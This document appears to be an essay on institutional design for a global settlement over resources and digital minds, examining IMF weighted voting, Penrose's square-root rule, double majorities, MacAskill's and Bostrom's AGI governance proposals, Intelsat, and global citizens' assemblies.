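GDP is a weighted average, with 60% measured at market exchange rates and 40% at exchange rates that correct for lower prices in poor countries. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world, mostly for trade. Variability measures how much the country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, as a rough guide to how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves are the country's holdings of foreign currency and gold. A country with 10% of world GDP, 8% of openness, 6% of variability and 20% of reserves would score 5 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1, or 9.3%.

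The exponent of 0.95 is the compression factor, which narrows the gap between large and small countries. If one country's score is 1,000 times another's, compression reduces the ratio to about 700. The Fund then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The formula does not include population.

The quota formula provides only a starting point, because governments negotiate the actual quotas. On the Fund's blended measure, China's economy is about 92% as large as that of the United States, but China has only 37% as many votes.

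### The American veto

At the end of April 2025, the United States had 16.49% of the votes in the Fund, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08%, Germany 5.31%, and France and the United Kingdom 4.03% each. India had 2.63%. Tricontinental, a research institute that campaigns for the global South, calculates that one person in the global North counts for as much in the Fund as nine in the South.

A simple majority can approve loans and many other decisions, but the most important ones need 70% or 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The 85% rule covers changes to quotas and amendments to the Fund's founding treaty. The United States is the only member that can block these decisions alone, because all the other members together hold 83.51% of the votes.

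Groups of countries with about 15% of the votes can block decisions that need an 85% majority, if they vote together. The 27 EU countries have about 25.5%. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS group, have 14.1%, just short of the threshold. The five states that joined the group in 2024 and 2025 bring it to 16.8%.

The Fund's executive board handles most business and usually tries to reach consensus without a formal vote. The largest members each have their own director, but most countries share one, who has to cast the group's votes as a block. In April 2025 a South Korean director cast Tuvalu's 1,477 votes along with those of South Korea, Australia and a dozen other countries.

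### Why the weights hardly change

The 85% rule also protects the existing distribution of votes, because the members that would lose influence can refuse to change it. Governments agreed in 2010 to move votes towards large emerging economies, but the US Congress didn't approve the change until December 2015. Governments haven't agreed on another major shift since.

In 2023 members settled for raising all quotas by half under the 16th General Review of Quotas. TRENDS MENA's *IMF agrees on rise in funding, extra Africa board seat* reports that voting shares stayed the same, though sub-Saharan Africa gained a third seat on the board. Even this increase has stalled, because it needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas and so cannot take effect without the United States, which has more than 17%. According to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025), 132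 members with 72.78% of quotas had consented by 29 October 2025. Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026) reports that the United States had still not ratified the increase in April 2026. In May the board gave members another six months to consent.

The next review, the 17th, is supposed to reconsider the weights. In principles published in April 2026 to guide it, the IMF (2026) acknowledges that members disagree about whether the 2008 formula still works, and says they have agreed to develop a new one. But under these principles, reforms should be gradual and "widely acceptable" and should avoid changing any country's share excessively in a single review. On 17 October 2026 the Fund's steering committee of finance ministers and central bankers, meeting in Bangkok, was still urging members to finish approving the 2023 increase. China asked for a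 new formula and a clear timetable, according to its central bank's account, reprinted in TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*.

Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, predict that people will regard the 17th review as illegitimate if it leaves the formula and the vote shares unchanged. They also report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role. A settlement body that used weighted voting would need a way to update the weights without depending on the countries with the most to lose.

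### Votes that never count

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its voting power, which is how often its vote can change the result. Suppose a body has three members, with 45, 45 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 67. The two large members can pass anything together, and if they disagree, the small member's 10 votes bring either of them to only 55. The small member therefore has 10% of the votes but no voting power.

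If the body lowers the threshold to 51, any two members can pass a decision. Each member now decides the result whenever the other two disagree, so the small member has as much power as each large one, although nobody's votes have changed.

Luxembourg was in a similar position in the council of the European Economic Community from 1958 to 1972. France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could have changed the result only if the others had cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

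When the Fund decides by simple majority, the United States has more power than its 16.49% of the votes suggests. If every member voted by tossing a coin, the many small votes would mostly cancel out, and by a rough calculation the American vote would decide about three quarters of the outcomes. Japan, with more than a third as many votes as the United States, would decide about one in six. In a 2002 study of the Fund's voting power, the economist Dennis Leech also found that weighted voting gave the United States a larger share of the power than of the votes.

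The 85% rule lets the United States block a change but makes it much harder for the country to pass one. A great power that mainly wanted to keep what it had would prefer a high threshold, whereas one that needed a settlement quickly would not. Anyone designing a settlement body would need to choose the weights and the threshold together.

### Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946 the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose asked how many votes each country would need in a world assembly for every person on Earth to have equal influence. On his assumptions, votes in proportion to population give people in large countries more influence than people in small ones.

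Suppose each country holds a ballot and its delegate votes as the majority wants. One citizen's vote decides the country's position only if everyone else's votes are tied. Penrose assumed that voters decide independently and are equally likely to choose either side. With three voters, the other two tie in two of four possible cases, so each voter has a 1 in 2 chance of being decisive. With five voters, the other four tie in six of 16 cases, so the chance falls to 3 in 8.

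For a large country with N voters, the chance is close to √(2/(πN)), or about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters and 1 in 12,500 for 100 million. Because the chance is inversely proportional to the square root of N, multiplying the number of voters by 100 divides each citizen's chance by only 10.

A citizen's influence on the assembly is the chance of deciding the country's position multiplied by the chance that the country then decides the assembly's vote. For all citizens to have equal influence, a country's chance of deciding the vote has to rise with the square root of its population. A country with 100 times as many people should therefore have ten times as much voting power. If it had 100 times as much, each of its citizens would have ten times the influence of a citizen of the smaller country.

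Strictly, the rule concerns power, not votes. The mathematician Wojciech Słomczyński and the physicist Karol Życzkowski calculated that each European Union member's share of power would nearly equal its share of votes if votes were proportional to the square root of population and decisions needed about 62% of the votes. The Polish government campaigned for square-root voting in 2007, but most of the other members rejected it.

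The assumption of independence is hard to defend. If 100 million people voted by tossing coins, the typical winning margin would be about 0.01 percentage points. Real elections are rarely that close, because people in the same country share news, parties, religions and economic interests. In 2004 Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the rule on American and European elections and found that results in large electorates were much less close than it predicts. If the typical percentage margin hardly depends on a country's size, the chance of a tie is roughly proportional to 1/N, and equal influence requires votes proportional to population after all.

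In a more general model that Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson published in 2006, the best weights depend on how opinions cluster inside each country. If everyone decides independently, a country's weight should be roughly proportional to the square root of its population. If a country consists of blocs of a fixed size whose members think alike, its weight should be proportional to the number of blocs. Nobody knows how opinion on humanity's share would cluster. People might divide by religion, or by whether they owned shares in the companies that ran digital minds, and these divisions would cross national borders.

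Penrose's argument also depends on the national ballot. If a government doesn't ask its people, they have no influence on its delegate, however much weight the delegate's vote has.

### Schwartzberg's compromise

The American geographer Joseph Schwartzberg proposed a formula for a reformed UN that combines three principles:

weight = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the state's share of the population of all members and C is its share of contributions to the UN budget. M is its share of the membership, which is the same for every state, now 1/193 or 0.52%. The formula therefore distributes a third of all votes by population, a third by contributions and a third equally. The Fund distributes 5.5% of its votes equally among members and the rest according to their quotas.

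The table shows the share of votes that five countries would have under different rules. It uses UN population estimates for 2025, Fund votes from April 2025, and the UN's 2025–2027 scale for dividing its regular budget.

| Country | Equal votes | Population | Square root of population | Fund votes | Schwartzberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 16.5 | 8.9 |
| China | 0.5 | 17.2 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 12.6 |
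| India | 0.5 | 17.8 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| Nigeria | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Tuvalu | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.2 |

The choice of rule greatly changes a country's share of the votes. India has more than four times as many votes as the United States if votes follow population, and less than a sixth as many in the Fund. Nigeria, the sixth most populous country in the world, has about as small a share in the Fund as it does under equal votes. Tuvalu does so well under Schwartzberg's formula because a third of the weight is divided equally among countries.

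The formula prevents the most extreme results that equal votes allow. The 129 least populous states, enough for a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly, would have only about 30% of the votes. No country comes close to a majority.

But the part of a country's weight that depends on contributions can change quickly. In an earlier calculation of Schwartzberg's weights, the United States had 9.1%, China 7.7% and Japan 7.3%. China's share of the UN budget has since risen to 20% and Japan's has fallen, so China now comes first and Japan has about 3%. Few people would think Japan's claim to a say in humanity's future fell by more than half in those years.

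### Which weights would suit a settlement

Weighting votes by money makes sense for a lender. Members that provide more of the Fund's money lose more when a borrower doesn't repay, and they might stop contributing if borrowers could outvote them. A recent plan for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence also uses weighted votes. A settlement is different, because rich countries would not have paid for humanity's share. They might have to finance inspections and compensation, which would justify giving them more influence over those budgets but not over how much everyone else keeps.

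Economic weights would also let digital minds change the balance of votes among humans, even if nobody counted them as people. Suppose a state produces 10 of the world's 100 units of output, then runs so many digital minds that its output grows tenfold while everyone else's stays the same. It now produces 100 units out of 190, or 53%. If votes followed output, this state could pass any simple-majority decision alone, even if its human population had not changed. The Fund's compression factor would hardly reduce this effect.

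Population is a better basis for a decision about all humans, provided that only humans are counted. Unelected governments would still cast many of the votes, however. Population shares also change quickly. UN projections suggest that by 2100 China's share of the world's people will fall from 17% to about 6%, while Nigeria's will rise from 3% to nearly 5%. A settlement meant to last for centuries would need regular updates to its vote shares, or it would give too much say to the countries that were large when it began.

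None of these weights reflects who would lose most. A limit on human energy use would take more from rich countries in total, but a small reduction could be far worse for a family in Niger that barely had enough. A tax on oil or farmland to support digital minds would burden a different set of countries. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stakes in it. This principle is attractive for a settlement because someone whose subsistence is at risk seems entitled to more say than someone who would give up a luxury.

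It would be very hard to write a voting formula based on how much each country stands to lose, because that amount depends on the proposal. The body would need new weights for every vote, and each government would have a reason to exaggerate its potential loss. Extra votes might not help the biggest losers either. As the three-member example shows, a member can hold a tenth of the votes and still be unable to stop anything. People near subsistence would probably be safer with a guaranteed minimum and a right to compensation above it. Votes weighted by population could then decide most of what remained.

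### Double majorities

A body can count votes in two ways and require a majority on both, whereas Schwartzberg averages different principles into one weight. For example, the IMF says its founding treaty can be amended only if three-fifths of the members agree and those members hold 85% of the votes. The three-fifths requirement stops a few rich countries from rewriting the rules by themselves, but it doesn't weaken the American veto.

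To pass a measure, the EU's council usually needs the votes of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Switzerland amends its constitution only if a majority of voters and a majority of cantons agree. In November 2020, a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for harm they did abroad won 50.7% of the vote but failed because most cantons rejected it. The Seabed Authority's chambers apply the same idea to groups of states chosen by economic interest.

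The simplest version for a settlement would require a majority of states and a majority of the world's people. Small states could no longer impose a decision on most of humanity, and the seven most populous countries, which have just over half the world's people, couldn't impose one on the other 186. A settlement that passed would have a broader claim to represent humanity than a General Assembly resolution, although governments would still cast the votes.

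But a double majority makes decisions easier to block. The 97 least populous states, with less than 4% of humanity, could still block any decision, and so could the seven most populous. If the body required two-thirds of the world's people, India and China together could block a decision. Rich countries would also have little protection, since they are a minority by both counts. They would probably demand a third majority, perhaps weighted by contributions, which would give the United States or a small group of its allies another way to block decisions.

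A blocked vote does little harm when the existing rules are tolerable, as they usually are in the EU or Switzerland. But without a settlement on dividing resources, digital minds and their owners would keep acquiring them while the votes failed. A treaty could reduce this problem by setting a provisional share for humans that applied until both majorities agreed on another. However, any group able to block a replacement could then keep the provisional share in force indefinitely, so the states that wrote the treaty would have to justify it almost as carefully as a permanent one.

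## Two proposals for an American-led settlement

The United States can block the IMF's most important decisions but can't make them alone. In two notes published in early 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed arrangements that would give it a much larger role in deciding what happens once AI becomes very powerful. One is an emergency conference whose agenda would include the rights of digital beings and the control of newly valuable resources. The other is a joint project to build advanced AI, which might become strong enough to impose a settlement on everyone. Both notes belong to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) from the research organisation Forethought, which regards most of the series as work in progress that it doesn't currently plan to take further.

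### A month to write the treaties

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes a convention to govern the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. The convention would start when AI crossed a threshold defined in advance. A panel of leading experts would decide when that had happened, using test results, investment figures and economic statistics as guidelines.

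The threshold has to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over, and while other countries can still put pressure on the leading country, for instance by refusing to supply essential equipment. But it also has to come late enough for politicians to see the urgency and AI systems to be good enough to help the delegates think.

At that point the United States would pause its most advanced AI development for a month, as it had promised. Any other country could send delegates if it verifiably paused too and did nothing aggressive, such as stealing AI models. Together the countries would draft a series of treaties. The suggested agenda includes new weapons, limits on further AI development, the protection of democracy, the rights of digital beings, and restrictions on the kinds of AI system anyone may create. It also includes resources that new technology would make valuable, such as deuterium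 in seawater (a fuel for fusion power), the ocean surface for solar panels, and solar power in space.

MacAskill thinks a declared threshold would make it easier for politicians to act, because they would have a distinct event to respond to instead of a gradual acceleration. The United States would also lose little from a month's pause if it was more than a month ahead, and the delegates could extend the pause.

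Most states could easily meet the entry condition, since they have no frontier AI development to pause. In return, they would get a chance to give their views. MacAskill expects the United States to keep the final say, and compares this to the founding of the UN, whose members joined under a Charter that MacAskill describes as almost entirely American. MacAskill decides against giving other countries more power on the grounds that it would make the plan much less feasible.

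A month is very short for this agenda. The San Francisco conference of 1945 took two months to finish the UN Charter, and the great powers had agreed on much of the draft the year before. MacAskill hopes that governments and think tanks would do much of the work in advance, and relies on AI to speed up the rest. Using AI creates another difficulty, because the delegates would be deciding what digital beings are owed with advice from AI systems that might themselves be digital beings, and that companies in the host country had probably built.

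One objection is that the treaties would mean little if the United States became overwhelmingly powerful soon afterwards. MacAskill replies that the United States might choose to honor them anyway, or that the delegates could agree to develop AI jointly from then on. The second note describes what such a project might look like.

### How Intelsat worked

The model for the project is Intelsat, an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar tell its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Congress passed the Communications Satellite Act in August 1962, and two years later the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Intelsat's first satellite went up in 1965. By 1969 the network covered every inhabited continent, in time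 to broadcast the Moon landing.

Within a month of the Act, American officials had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. They feared that the Soviet Union would cause delays and that poor countries would want one vote per state. Intelsat instead based votes on expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% and guaranteed it at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't hold up those decisions forever. In practice, the members took most decisions unanimously.

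In exchange for these favourable terms, the United States promised to renegotiate them later, and it kept that promise. Talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American share of the votes at 40% and ended the management role of COMSAT, an American company. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business.

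### Fifty-two per cent of the votes

MacAskill applies this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding countries. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with one another, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join later.

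Members would train the most advanced AI only within the project or with its permission. A non-member that also refrained from training such AI on its own and committed no aggression would be "in good standing". All other states would lose access to AI-related trade. This is a stronger version of the pressure that the ozone treaties put on non-parties.

Votes would follow equity, meaning ownership of the project:

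- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
- 10% for all states in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population;
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Ordinary decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. Major decisions include limits on the principles built into the AI, when to release it, whether a state is in good standing, and any amendment to the treaty.

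The founders together have 67%, a third of a percentage point more than the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so they don't need the support of any other state. The United States alone can block any decision, since everyone else has 48%. Even if the rest of the world bought every share on offer, it would have only 33%, just too little to block a major decision that all the founders supported.

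In MacAskill's summary of the plan, at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to a major decision. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this safeguard. The omission could matter because shares held by companies and individuals would carry no votes. If these investors bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points of equity, or 67.5% of the votes. It could then make major decisions alone if the treaty's two-thirds threshold applied to votes actually held.

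The nine founders together have roughly 770 million people, a little over 9% of humanity. India alone has nearly 1.5 billion by Worldometer's count for 2026. Its guaranteed stake in the project would be about 0.9%, or 1.0% if the founders took no part of the 10% set aside for states in good standing. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, New Zealand, with about 5 million people, would have almost twice India's stake.

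The board is open to countries that provide more than 1% of the investment, and India might not get a seat because its guaranteed stake would be a gift. It's also unclear whether that stake would carry votes, since the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. India could buy more, but even if it bought the entire 23%, it would have about 24% and couldn't block a major decision by itself.

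### What outsiders would get

MacAskill admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and isn't happy about it, but argues that nothing broader may be feasible. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another posting of the same note, MacAskill assumes that such a plan can't succeed without the United States and that the United States wouldn't accept less influence. In another footnote, MacAskill reports becoming more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI do what people intend.

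States in good standing would receive some of the profits, access to AI models, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The draft treaty also promises them "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". This is the closest either note comes to a settlement, but it concerns how humans would divide resources among themselves and leaves open how much should go to digital minds.

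The draft doesn't define "fair" or list the division of resources as a major decision. Read literally, the draft makes it an ordinary decision, so the United States could determine everyone's fair share with its 52%. The founders could also vote to remove a state's good standing, and the state would then lose both the guaranteed stake and the promise. An outsider would have no vote and no court to appeal to. Most of humanity would depend on the founders' goodwill, which may be real but wouldn't be enforceable.

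### Whether haste excuses a narrow mandate

If AGI were only a few years away, a treaty open to every state might come too late. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why that could be serious. Whoever builds the first AGI has to choose the principles it follows, and the obvious arrangement would give the project's board the final say. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm its rivals and keep others away from resources in space, which would make it a world government that nobody had decided to create.

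In that situation the greatest danger is a dictatorship, and a group of democracies would be much better than one leader. The note compares how many people are represented, in orders of magnitude. Going from one person in charge to a hundred million people adds eight, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion adds only about one. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

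Orders of magnitude are a bad way to measure authority, because the last one contains nine out of ten people, who have as strong a claim to be asked as the first tenth. They may be a sensible way to measure the variety of moral views in a group, since the hundred-millionth member probably adds few new ones. According to the note, neither arrangement would represent future people, animals or digital minds, who make up most beings with moral status. But the difficulty of representing them is no reason to leave out people who could be asked now.

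The argument from feasibility also depends on who is making it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out in the early 1990s that a bystander can reasonably tell parents to pay a ransom because they won't otherwise get their child back, but the kidnapper can't use the same argument to justify taking the money. MacAskill can tell India that the United States won't accept less than 52%, and that India would do better under this plan than under a purely American one. That may be good advice, but it doesn't show that the United States has a right to 52%, because its own refusal would be the only obstacle to a fairer division.

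Urgency can justify some exceptional powers. The Roman republic, for instance, could appoint a dictator in a crisis, traditionally for a particular task and no more than six months. By the same reasoning, a few governments might be entitled to stop a dangerous training run or secure a stolen model without waiting for everyone's consent. That authority would cover only urgent decisions, and a lasting division of sunlight or deuterium isn't urgent as long as nobody takes them in the meantime.

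MacAskill's project might qualify for the exception that Buchanan and Keohane make for grim situations, but only if there were no acceptable alternative and the founders would later give up what they had gained.

### Bostrom's alternative: selling shares to everyone

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes what he thinks is a more practical alternative to a project run by governments. One or more ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments all over the world could buy shares in them. A government, probably the American one, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them. Rivals such as China could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20% per country.

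This proposal would be quicker to set up than a treaty organisation, because it uses existing company law and needs little public money. It also gives rich and powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose expropriation. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. A purely American project would score 0.96, even if all Americans had an equal stake, because everyone else would have nothing.

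By the same method, the votes in MacAskill's plan would score roughly 0.8 if companies bought all the shares on offer, and less if poorer countries bought them. This treats the citizens of each country as equals and assumes that outsiders' stakes carry votes. So by Bostrom's own measure, the joint project looks more equal than open investment, although the comparison generously assumes that governments vote on behalf of all their citizens.

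When Bostrom's paper appeared on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the plan would legitimise enormous rewards for founders and early investors who had increased the risk of human extinction. Bostrom replied that the founders and investors had acted under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the largest gains more heavily.

Open investment has a more basic weakness as a source of authority over resources. Buying a share gives someone a say in what a company does with its own property, but not a right to decide what happens to unowned sunlight. If digital minds could own property, they could also buy shares and the votes that come with them, and might end up controlling both sides of any bargain.

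Bostrom notes that generosity might make ownership less important. If one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive today could have about ten solar systems. This would be enough for almost any human purpose, but the recipients would have had no part in deciding how much humans kept.

### Undoing an interim arrangement

MacAskill and Bostrom both treat their plans as temporary. Bostrom's is mainly for the period before full superintelligence. MacAskill's draft treaty requires definitive arrangements within five years of AGI being developed or by 2045, whichever comes first. Leaving the final decisions until later is sensible because people will understand the problem better by then and may have superintelligent advisers.

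The draft doesn't specify who would take part in those later talks or what would happen if they failed. If new terms for the AGI project counted as an amendment, the United States could block them and keep its 52%. Intelsat's interim agreements were more specific. They required the United States to call a conference and guaranteed that the definitive terms would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and that all parties could help decide policy.

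A promise to reconsider can also lapse. The UN Charter provided for a vote on holding a review conference if none had taken place within ten years. In 1955 the General Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", but the conference has never taken place.

Intelsat's promise held partly because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and because the United States needed other countries to host ground stations. With AGI the lead might grow instead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States might then be less willing to trade away later influence. MacAskill considers a world in which the economy doubles every year. If the project's industrial capacity grew that fast, it would be 32 times as large after five years, and the founders would need much less from anyone else by the time of the talks.

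MacAskill suggests physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing hardware would be outside the United States, all the founders would have switches to shut down the project's data centres, and unlocking the AI models would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. He concedes in a footnote that the United States might not accept the switches. Even if it did, the switches would protect the other founders from the United States but would not protect India from the founders. They would also be much less effective once someone could build new data centres that the switches couldn't shut down.

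American history gives reasons for caution. Bostrom recalls that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the Second World War, but in 1946 Congress cut off the allies who had helped build the bomb. In an 1868 treaty, the United States guaranteed the Black Hills of South Dakota to the Sioux, but its army seized the land in 1876–77 after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled the taking illegal and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have refused the money, now worth about $2 billion with interest, because they want the land back.

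Bostrom uses these cases to argue that the American constitution protects shareholders better than treaties protect foreign governments. But the award to the Sioux rested on the constitution's protection of property, and after more than a century they were offered money rather than the return of their land. A later conference on humanity's share could similarly find that the interim body had taken far too much and still be unable to recover it. Voting shares are easier to correct, as Intelsat's members showed when they limited the American share to 40%.

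Creating digital minds would be even harder to undo. If the project created billions of them during the interim period and gave them most of the new energy supply, people who had never agreed to that division might later have to either accept it or shut the minds down.

An interim body could avoid much of this if its mandate covered only a standstill, in which nobody claimed new resources or created digital minds in large numbers until a broader body had decided. MacAskill mentions a similar restriction on taking resources in space, so that decisions about them could come later. Imposing a standstill requires much less authority than dividing resources, because it leaves more options open. But it isn't neutral, because it protects whatever people already own, and every year of delay would harm poor countries that need the new energy. The standstill would also need an end date that no single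 founder could extend.

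## Citizens' assemblies and a world parliament: mandates without states

Governments would cast most of the votes under MacAskill's plan, and shareholders would under Bostrom's. Other people want to ask humanity more directly. They could use sortition (choosing decision-makers by lottery, as many courts choose juries) or elections for a world parliament. Nobody has held such an election yet, but organisers have twice chosen a small assembly by lottery from the whole world.

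### The Global Assembly of 2021

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery spend days or weeks hearing evidence, discuss it in small groups and agree on recommendations. Usually a government or parliament commissions the assembly and decides how to respond. The Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, which met online from October to December 2021, had no such sponsor. Two of its organisers, Mellier and Wilson, point out in *A Global Citizens' Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023) that no one is in charge of global governance, so no one could give them a mandate. Civil society groups set up the assembly themselves and tried to connect it to COP26, the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

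*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023), an evaluation of the process, describes the lottery. An algorithm picked 100 points on the world map and was more likely to pick places where more people live. China and India got 18 points each, and the United States got five. A local organisation near each point then recruited four to six people, creating a pool of 675. A second lottery took one person from each point so that the group matched the world by gender, age, education and attitude to climate change. About a third of the members had left school before the age of 12 or never attended, and about a third did not think climate change was a global crisis.

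Local recruitment was less random than the organisers intended. They wanted at least two degrees of separation between recruiters and members, but some recruiters turned to friends and acquaintances because of the pandemic, war or crime. One recruiter in a Latin American city told the evaluators that approaching strangers in the street was too dangerous.

The members deliberated for 68 hours, mostly on video calls in groups of four to six. English was the common language, and 64% of members needed a translator. Translation quality varied a lot. One member from South Asia understood another member's Hindi and noticed that the translator was changing the speaker's opinions. Other translators had to condense long stories into a sentence. Each member received $600, but taking part was much harder for some than for others. One woman in South America rode twelve kilometres by motorbike to the next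 village to join the calls, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen.

The Global Assembly (2022) summarises the resulting People's Declaration in seven points. Among other things, the members wanted governments to enforce the Paris Agreement on climate change, with responsibilities that reflect each country's means and past emissions. They also declared that nature has intrinsic value and rights, and that the law should protect it from "ecocide". Since this all-human assembly gave moral standing to nonhuman things, one that considered digital minds might not bargain very hard for humanity's share.

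The organisers raised $972,535, mostly from charitable foundations, which comes to less than $10,000 per member. Ninety-eight members stayed to the end.

Curato and colleagues found that the assembly had only a modest effect on COP26. The UN Secretary-General endorsed it, and members presented a draft of their declaration on the first day, but no government had agreed to respond. The question was also very broad, so the answers gave negotiators little they could use. Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence*, describe a dilemma for any successor. Institutions can easily ignore an assembly that has no links to them, but an assembly that is too close to them may lose its ability to criticise. They recommend linking an assembly to several institutions, with each side required to consider the other's reasons.

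About 85% of the assembly's members came from the global South, but six of the ten people in charge were based in Europe. The evaluators also found no independent board to handle complaints. These problems would matter more in a body that divided the world's resources than in a pilot, because whoever chose the question and the experts would hold much of the power.

### A second assembly, and plans for AI

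A second global assembly, on food and climate, met online for 42 hours between January and March 2026. Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* explains that the new lottery capped the number of members from each country and region, included at least 60 countries, and gave slightly more weight to people in places vulnerable to climate change. The 105 members agreed on 22 "calls to action". Wilson, who also helped to organise the 2021 assembly, reports in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026) that each call had at least 85% support. One called for at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices. A coalition that includes Brazil has endorsed the process, giving it more institutional support than the first assembly had at the start. No government has to adopt the results.

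Many similar proposals concern AI. One, published in Fortune (2023), called for a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and draw up a universal bill of rights to guide its development. According to Democracy Without Borders, a coalition launched in Paris in February 2025 planned to involve 10,000 citizens from over 100 countries. Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI* describes a student assembly as the coalition's first experiment. In July 2026, campaigners met at the UN in Geneva to plan a "citizens' track" linked to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI and an AI summit in 2027. Davies (2026), in *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*, says the meeting was meant to design practical next steps, so the track was still at an early stage.

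Companies have also asked the public about AI. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Meta chose the subject and was not bound by the answers, so this was unusually thoughtful market research and gave nobody a mandate.

### What a hundred people can represent

If 100 people represent 8.2 billion, each of them stands for about 82 million. Fewer than 20 countries have that many inhabitants.

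Suppose a lottery made 100 independent draws, with the same chance for everyone on Earth. If a country has a share s of the world's population, the chance that it gets no member is:

(1 − s)^100

A country of 10 million people would have no member in about 89% of assemblies. Tuvalu would have a member in about one of every 8,000. Even a country the size of Japan would have none about a fifth of the time. In 2021, Japan and Mexico had no members, though Singapore had one. Country quotas can reduce this problem, but 105 seats aren't enough for 193 states to have one each.

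Defenders of sortition can reply that members represent kinds of people, and a farmer in Mozambique may understand a farmer in Malawi better than Malawi's own government does. This is a good reply when the main disagreements cut across borders, but a weaker one when an assembly has to decide which countries' land or power stations should contribute to a settlement.

Sampling error is a separate problem. Suppose a share p of humanity would support a proposal after the same deliberation. With n randomly chosen members, the assembly's result will fall within this distance of p about 95% of the time:

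1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 100 randomly selected members and an evenly divided public, the 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points. If 55% of humanity would support a settlement, there is a 13% chance that most of the assembly would oppose it. With 1,000 members, that chance would be less than 0.1%. A high threshold also reduces the risk of a misleading majority. When 85% of 105 members support a proposal, sampling error alone is very unlikely to have produced the majority.

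But these formulas assume that the lottery is random and that everyone it picks agrees to come. They don't account for recruiters who invite their friends, or for people who can't spare 68 hours.

Larger assemblies are affordable. At the 2021 cost per member, an assembly of 10,000 would cost less than $100 million, about 3% of the UN's regular budget. Maintaining the quality of discussion is harder. World Wide Views, which Conway-Lamb and colleagues mention, involved 10,000 people from 76 countries before the 2015 Paris climate summit, but it lasted one day and people deliberated only within their own countries.

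### The people outside the room

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that such assemblies shouldn't make binding decisions, even if their members are a perfect sample of the public. Supporters of sortition think that an assembly's conclusions show what the public would think if it had the time and information. Lafont objects that everyone outside the assembly would have to defer to it blindly, since they haven't heard the evidence or the arguments and can't remove the members.

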